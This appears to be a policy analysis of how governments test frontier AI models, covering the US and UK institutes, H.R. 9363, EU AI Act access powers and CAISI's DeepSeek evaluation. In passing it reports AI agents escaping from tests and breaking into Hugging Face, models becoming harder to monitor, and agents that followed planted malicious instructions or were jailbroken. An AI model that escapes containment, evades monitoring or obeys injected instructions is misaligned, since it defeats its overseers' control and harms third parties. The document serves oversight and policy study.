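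UK AISI depends on developers for access, but in 2026 it published unwelcome results about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and developers kept giving it new models. This suggests that dependence on access doesn't necessarily make a verifier timid, though the public record can't show whether the institute held back other reports to protect its access. A better test would have reviewers with no ties to any developer judge severity from anonymized transcripts, then compare their judgments with the institute's. If the institute's were consistently milder for one company, the difference would warrant investigation.

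Developers may also want a strong verifier for their own reasons. OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role and in June called for it to have more resources. The company could want better testing, or it could prefer a familiar civilian center to security officials who might delay its launches. Its support is therefore weak evidence for or against CAISI's independence.

### A founding law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the American center a legal basis. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on June 18 with four co-sponsors, including Democrat Valerie Foushee (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

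The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to keep a testing center within NIST, renamed again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would evaluate models under voluntary agreements, assess foreign models and help develop standards, but it would have no power to regulate. In committee, members added work on AI agents and on AI systems that do AI research.

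If the bill had been law in 2026, closing the center would have required an act of Congress, at least until the law expired after five years. Excluding the center from White House meetings on AI policy would have been illegal, because the bill gives its director a place in them. The director could also have sent assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the bill wouldn't have protected Burns, since the commerce secretary appoints the director and the text sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal. The secretary could also have allowed the same informal reporting to the White House.

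One clause in the bill would make the center less useful than it is now. It would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gives the center about an activity to regulate that activity. Developers would probably share more as a result, but if a company's own documents showed that it had broken a safety law, the center couldn't pass them to a regulator to act on. The bill could keep most of the benefit by making exceptions for serious danger and for false statements to the center.

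The House hadn't voted on the bill by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped to combine it with other parts of the Great American AI Act, the larger draft it came from, for a vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on November 24 that House Republicans wanted to pass the package before the new Congress meets on January 3.

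There was still no sign of a vote at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, and that Obernolte's Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without him on a related safety bill. Any bill that hasn't become law by January 3 lapses and must be reintroduced. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version would have a good chance, as long as its sponsors keep it separate from the argument over state AI laws.

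### A protected budget

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress decides each year how much money to provide, so the bill could pass in full and still leave the center with $10 million.

Nearly everyone involved thinks $20 million is too little. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources say a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, thought the center might need even more than the proposed increase (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). The version Vedomosti describes provides $100 million a year, but only until 2029.

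More money wouldn't help much under the bill's hiring rules. The center could appoint only 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay scales, at up to the vice president's official salary of a little under $300,000. Fifteen salaries of $290,000 would total about $4.4 million, or 22% of a $20 million budget. Senior researchers at developers can earn several times as much, mostly in shares, so even the top rate would attract mainly people willing to earn less to do this work. Obernolte also proposed letting the center hire as many experts as it needs, but withdrew that amendment too.

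Funding for several years at a time would protect the center better than a larger sum that Congress has to renew every year. Even a compulsory levy on developers wouldn't make it independent of politicians, as the audit regulator's shrinking budget shows.

### A fixed-term director

A director is freer to publish an unwelcome report if they can't be dismissed for it. A five-year appointment would also outlast a presidential term and spare the staff three changes of leadership in a year. But it could keep a poor director in office for five years, so the law would have to allow dismissal for incompetence or misconduct.

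U.S. courts may not uphold strong protection against dismissal, since the audit regulator's board lost such protection in 2010. A weaker rule would let the president dismiss the director after giving Congress notice and reasons. That rule already covers inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them, so the rule does little to restrain a president who is willing to break it.

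Britain has a stronger model in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is likely to meet its budget targets. Its founding law gives it "complete discretion" over how it does this work. The finance minister can't appoint or dismiss its leading members without the consent of a parliamentary committee. The government could offer UK AISI's director the same terms at almost no cost, but securing them would take an act of Parliament.

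### A duty to publish or explain

Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish an evaluation. This at least gives the choice to the director rather than the White House, but a director whom the secretary can dismiss will probably follow the secretary's wishes. The center also couldn't publish information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent. This restriction may not cover test results, because they come from the center's own work, but a developer could argue that a result about an unreleased model reveals something it had shared in confidence.

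A law could bind the government as well as the developer by requiring the center to publish its findings within 30 days of a model's release. If the center withheld them, it would have to publish a notice by the same deadline identifying the model, who decided to withhold the findings, and the reason, such as a trade secret or a flaw the developer hasn't yet fixed. After six months, the center would have to publish the findings or renew the notice.

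Such a law would have made the halt in June 2026 visible model by model. Officials could still have withheld every report, but one of them would have had to sign each decision. They might have given "national security" as the reason every time, so someone with a security clearance who is outside the chain of command should read a sample of the withheld reports and publish how many were withheld with good reason.

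### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars testers from joining a developer for some time after they leave the institute. It works against the tours of duty that Kratsios wants, because someone who expects to return to industry after two years may not accept a third year without work. Limiting the ban to companies whose models the person has tested would help little, because a good tester will have worked on models from nearly all of the few large developers.

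The institute could pay departing experts during the ban. If five of 15 experts left each year and each received a full year's pay of $290,000, this would cost about $1.5 million a year, or 7% of a $20 million budget. A six-month ban would halve the cost and might be long enough, because what a tester knows about a developer's plans goes out of date quickly.

Rules that apply when testers join are less of a burden. The verifier could require new testers to sell any shares in developers and to stay off a former employer's models for a year or two. Such a rule would also have been fairer to Burns. If the White House worried that he would favor Anthropic, it could have had his deputy handle Anthropic's models. But no conflict-of-interest rule would have helped him if the White House objected to him because it disliked the company he came from, so a verifier needs protection from politicians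 as well as from companies.

### Oversight by the legislature

Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing. Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, also wrote to Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. By November the center still had no permanent director and had published no new reports, so letters from individual members evidently had little effect.

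Committees can do more, because their majorities can demand documents and witnesses. Democrats will have that power from January, and Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include looking into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. This oversight tends to weaken when the same party controls Congress and the White House. Oversight also pressures the center to produce findings that suit whoever is asking.

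Routine reporting depends less on who holds the majority in Congress. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to Congress on the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that affect national security. Congress could also require the report to include the number of models the center tested, the requests developers refused and the reports officials withheld. Members of the intelligence committees could see the classified details.

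### The case for executive control and secrecy

The administration's supporters can make a reasonable case for what it did. A model that can break into well-defended networks is a national security matter, and the president is responsible for the country's defense. If test results sit in a small office of the Commerce Department, the people who must respond may learn of them too late. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a bad decision, but they can't remove a director with a fixed term.

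Britain's experience supports part of this argument. UK AISI is part of the prime minister's department, and Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute has more influence across government than the American center and still publishes a great deal, so closeness to the head of government doesn't have to stop a verifier from publishing. But it publishes because British governments have let it, and the prime minister could give the same order the White House did at any time.

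Some testing has to be secret. Only the government can properly test whether a model knows classified information and might leak it, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Gold. But disclosing that a test took place, and whether the developer fixed what the testers found, would help a hospital choosing a model and tell a foreign spy little.

Executive control also brings conflicts of interest. The NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites. An agency that relies on a model may be reluctant to report a fault that would take it off the market. The Super Intelligence Force's task is to keep America ahead, so a report that the leading American model is unsafe would be unwelcome there. The Commerce Department had a similar conflict before the White House became involved, because its job is to promote economic growth.

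Expertise is another reason not to give the NSA all the testing. The American AI Security Act would have it review models' hacking skills and whether they could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, which are outside the agency's main field. The NSA could run the classified hacking tests and leave the rest to the civilian center, which would publish its own results along with a notice that a classified test had taken place. The classified findings would stay secret, but the public would still know which models the government had examined.

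## When does access need the force of law, and does it reach foreign companies?

UK AISI and its American counterpart can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to demand access since August 2, 2026. By early December there was no public sign that it had demanded access, though it had sent developers several sets of questions.

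### Consent or compulsion?

In spring 2026, the UK got further by asking for access than the EU did with a law in place. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that UK AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about the model and still had no access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked. This isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches, because the EU's enforcement powers hadn't started yet. The Commission also hadn't decided which of its departments would receive OpenAI's model, whereas UK AISI had been testing models since 2023.

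Voluntary access can be deeper than access required by law because testers need a company's help as well as its permission. An engineer who wants a test to go well will explain how to get the best performance out of the model, fix a broken login quickly and mention a version the testers didn't know existed. A company that could be fined will have lawyers read every answer first, and will probably supply only what the request names.

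A developer with a bad model has the most reason to withhold it from voluntary testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find 90% of serious faults when the developer helps them and 60% when a law forces it to let them in. If a third of the developers with seriously faulty models decline to volunteer them, testers also find only 60% of the faults under the voluntary scheme (two-thirds of 90%). If more than a third decline, testers find more faults under compulsion, even though they find a smaller share of those in each model they test.

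Legally required access also protects cooperative developers. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that delays a release by six weeks for testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, but a law can impose the same delay on both.

A state can combine legal requirements with negotiated access by setting a legal minimum for notice, testing time and model versions, and letting its testers negotiate for more. Developers would then know that they couldn't keep the testers out by refusing to negotiate.

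### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Companies from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

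The Commission's powers increase in strength, starting with Article 91, which lets it ask for the documents that the act makes a developer keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request has to state its purpose and a deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, but it doesn't set up a routine test of every major model. The office must first consult a board of the member states. It can then evaluate a model only if the developer's documents weren't enough to show whether the developer had complied, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

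The article mentions access through a programming interface and "source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, goes much further. Access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. This access may match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the testers' questions.

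On paper, this is more than most voluntary testers have had, so compulsory access doesn't have to be shallow. But the list is mostly about the model. Someone checking how a company ran its own tests would want to interview the people who ran them, and Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interviews. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates an AI system, such as a chatbot, that a company has built on its own model. These powers may help officials check companies that sell both models and systems, though the interviews and inspections would have to stay within the subject of that investigation.

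The regulation also requires the Commission, when it chooses outside experts, to consider any contract an expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared owners, managers or staff. A developer can object to an expert and give reasons, but it doesn't choose one. That is a big improvement on OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, in which OpenAI approves each member of the team. But the most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, already work with the developers, so if the Commission judges these ties strictly, it may have to turn away many of the people who know how to do the job.

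If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage.

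The European Commission can fine a company for withholding access or for giving false or incomplete answers. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit is €1.2 billion, several hundred times the $3 million that Illinois can fine a company for a repeat violation. In the inspection game described earlier, a false answer that gained such a company €300 million would be unprofitable if the chance of exposure and a full fine were above 25%.

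### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

The code's safety chapter requires outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Because the field is so small, a developer acting in good faith might still find no evaluator available.

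After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. These are close to the terms testers ask for. But the developer picks the evaluators, and the same exception applies for a similarly safe model.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told reporters in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The act requires developers to evaluate these models and to attack them in tests, but only the code of practice clearly requires them to use outsiders. A company that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own staff are enough, and no court has ruled on this yet.

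### How the EU has used its powers

In late August, Virkkunen announced the first requests for information through Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler dates the requests to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to August 29. Mätzler's date is more believable because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in these matters, and August 29 was a Saturday.

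The Commission sent one set of questions, on safety and security, to developers of some of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that it asked how companies keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is useful because a developer can give evaluators access and then ignore what they recommend.

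The other set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data. According to Arab48, Chinese companies were among the recipients. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 firms were about safety, but Mondaq says the questions to this larger group were about copyright and training data. It is therefore unclear whether any Chinese developer has had to explain its safety measures.

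Lawyers also differ on whether companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple" request but can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the developer "shall supply" the information. Because Article 101 allows fines for failing to supply it, a company that ignored a request would risk a fine even if the request was titled "simple".

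On September 11, after more reports of agents escaping from tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers "to get their house in order" and mentioned that the EU could recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission was also working on its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission will need these before it can make much use of Article 92, because an official with the right to see a model's weights also needs a safe place to run them.

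The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on November 6. Virkkunen said that both had reported incidents as the act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, a duty to report can't be enough, because companies can report only what they notice.

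Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices afterward. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter whose signatories, including three research and campaign groups, argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Four months into enforcement, there is no public evidence that the Commission has tested whether any of the answers to its questions are true.

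### Does the law cover a model that hasn't been released?

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Experts cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* therefore doubt that it covers the July break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests. A Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagreed. The official said the act doesn't apply while a test stays contained, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

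The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack harms the victim just as much whether or not the model used was on sale. But it stretches the text, and a company could challenge it in court. Even if the Commission won, it could use its powers only after something had gone wrong. The main advantage of testing before release is that the developer can still fix the model or drop it.

UK AISI has no legal powers but regularly sees models before release. The EU's AI Office has strong powers, but they may be hard to use until a model is on sale in Europe. A developer can offer its most dangerous model only to selected customers outside the EU, and European officials would then have little power over that model unless it escaped.

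The EU could reduce this gap by requiring developers to give the AI Office a set period of access before any European launch. Developers would still decide when and where to launch, but they could no longer launch in Europe before the office had access.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require large developers to publish or report information, and neither gives officials a right to test a model.

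| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A summary of the training data | The safety framework, and a report on each new model that states how far outside evaluators took part | The safety framework and similar reports |
| What officials receive | Documents on request; reports of serious incidents | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Reports of incidents within 72 hours; registration with a new state office |
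| Can officials test a model? | Yes, on the conditions in Article 92 | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 shows how a law's definitions can exclude a serious incident. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI might have had a fair argument that it didn't need to report the break-in to California, even though it was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year.

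A verifier can still use these disclosures. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so investigators can compare a company's published framework with its conduct. The summaries of internal use are even more valuable because they cover models that no outsider can buy. But the developer writes these summaries, and the state has no testers to check them for omissions. The Illinois audit law described earlier partly addresses this from 2028 by sending in private auditors.

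Britain has no comparable law. The Labour Party promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. UK AISI's success has probably made it easier to delay a bill, because ministers could point to tests that were going ahead without one.

### The White House asks to go first

In September 2026, the US government threatened the British institute's access in a way that the institute's agreements with developers didn't cover. Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government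 wanted to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg on September 25.

Anthropic appeared to be complying. It had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organizations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to foreign partners, but declined to comment to Politico. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and has not said publicly how it answered the request.

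The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1. He said it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The American official claimed that the policy "with every new frontier model" had been for the US to review it first. Both statements can be true if American testers finished with Astra early enough for the institute to test it before release.

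The American reasoning has some merit, because a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use a model that could break into them. UK AISI had also let agents loose on real people in July. But if the American tests take the full 30 days allowed by the June executive order and the British then need 20 working days, testing will take about eight weeks, compared with 30 days if both countries test at the same time. If a developer launches as soon as the Americans finish, the British can't test the model before release.

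The request had no publicly known legal force, but the same administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models earlier in the year, and the company had reason to think it might use them again. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that British officials played down the effect and stressed the two governments' close cooperation. They could do little more, because no British law could have made either company hand over a model.

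The dispute seems to have been short. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could give UK AISI early access again. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to that report when the Straits Times carried a Reuters account of it, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for its Zero Energy exercise, which is the best evidence that access continued, at least at OpenAI.

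The episode shows that a developer's goodwill isn't enough to secure access if its home government objects. A British law would have helped only partly. It could have kept a model off the British market until UK AISI had tested it, but Mythos 5.1 wasn't on sale there. If the US government turned its request into an export ban, a company ordered by Britain or the EU to hand over a model's weights would have to break one law or the other. Most American companies would presumably obey their own government and give up the foreign sales.

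The most reliable way to protect British access would therefore be an agreement between the two governments that lets both institutes start testing on the same day. Their 2024 partnership evidently didn't prevent the September request.

### What can a state without a leading developer do?

Most countries are in a weaker position than Britain. They have no leading developer, no large testing institute and no special relationship with Washington. Their people use the same models, and attackers can use those models against them.

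One answer is to share the work, as the international network of institutes has done through joint tests since 2024. In the first, British, American and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a later one, led by Singapore, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. An American developer might never do this kind of testing well by itself, since it needs people who can tell whether an answer in Telugu is harmful. A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents.

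The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone could download, so the testers didn't need a developer's permission. The exercises are therefore poor evidence that the network, which gives its members no right of access, could get them access to an unreleased model.

A state can also rely on another state's findings. Reading UK AISI's report on a model takes almost no resources, while a small country would struggle to build anything like Zero Energy. The country relying on the report still needs someone in government who understands it well enough to notice, for example, that the filters were off. The arrangement is also fragile, because if the September request had stood, every country that depended on British tests would have lost them when Britain did. The American center has published no model assessments since June, so its allies can rely only on what it tells them privately.

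A government's strongest leverage over a foreign developer is access to its market, but this works best for large markets. A developer that could lose all its European customers has a strong reason to accept a test. If a country provides only 1% of its revenue, the developer can launch there a few months late, or not at all. This happened even in the EU in 2024, when Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing uncertainty about the rules. A late launch also doesn't protect a country from foreign attackers who already have the model.

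South Korea has tried a milder form of this. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is too small to matter to a leading developer. Smaller states would do better to set common terms, so that a company that refused one state would lose the business of all of them. They could start with government purchasing, where a state can require a test as a condition of a contract without passing a new law.

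### Testing DeepSeek without an agreement

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without asking anyone. CAISI did this in September 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 and ran them on its own servers. It compared them with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4 from Anthropic. The evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

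| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work |
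| Jailbreaks | With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreak result is the most useful to a potential customer. The gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to come from chance or a small change in method, and the technique was widely known, so an attacker wouldn't have needed any skill. The hijacking result matters to a company that wants an agent to read its email, because hijacked agents in the simulation sent phishing messages, ran malware and gave away passwords.

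CAISI also compared costs, which tested a claim many people had accepted without checking: that DeepSeek's models were much cheaper to use. On the tasks CAISI chose, they were not much cheaper than one American model. Prices change quickly, though, and a customer running the models on its own computers would have different costs.

The test is open to fair criticism. Because CAISI ran the bare models, its results apply to a company that hosts the model itself and adds no filters, but they don't show how well any filters in DeepSeek's own app work. The political comparison covered only one government's narratives, so it can't show whether the American models have slants of their own. The software developer Eric Hartford objected that the report treated ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a security threat, with no evidence of a hidden backdoor or of data going to China.

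Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department also promotes American business, made the criticism easier by using the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His remark doesn't make the numbers wrong, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and repeat much of the work. A foreign government that suspects bias should run the tests itself. No outsider can repeat CAISI's tests of unreleased American models in this way.

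The center has since assessed other Chinese models, including GLM-5.2. But this method works only for developers that publish their weights, and only after they have done so, which is too late for a recall to do much good. A government can order the developer to take down the file but can't get back the copies people have already downloaded.
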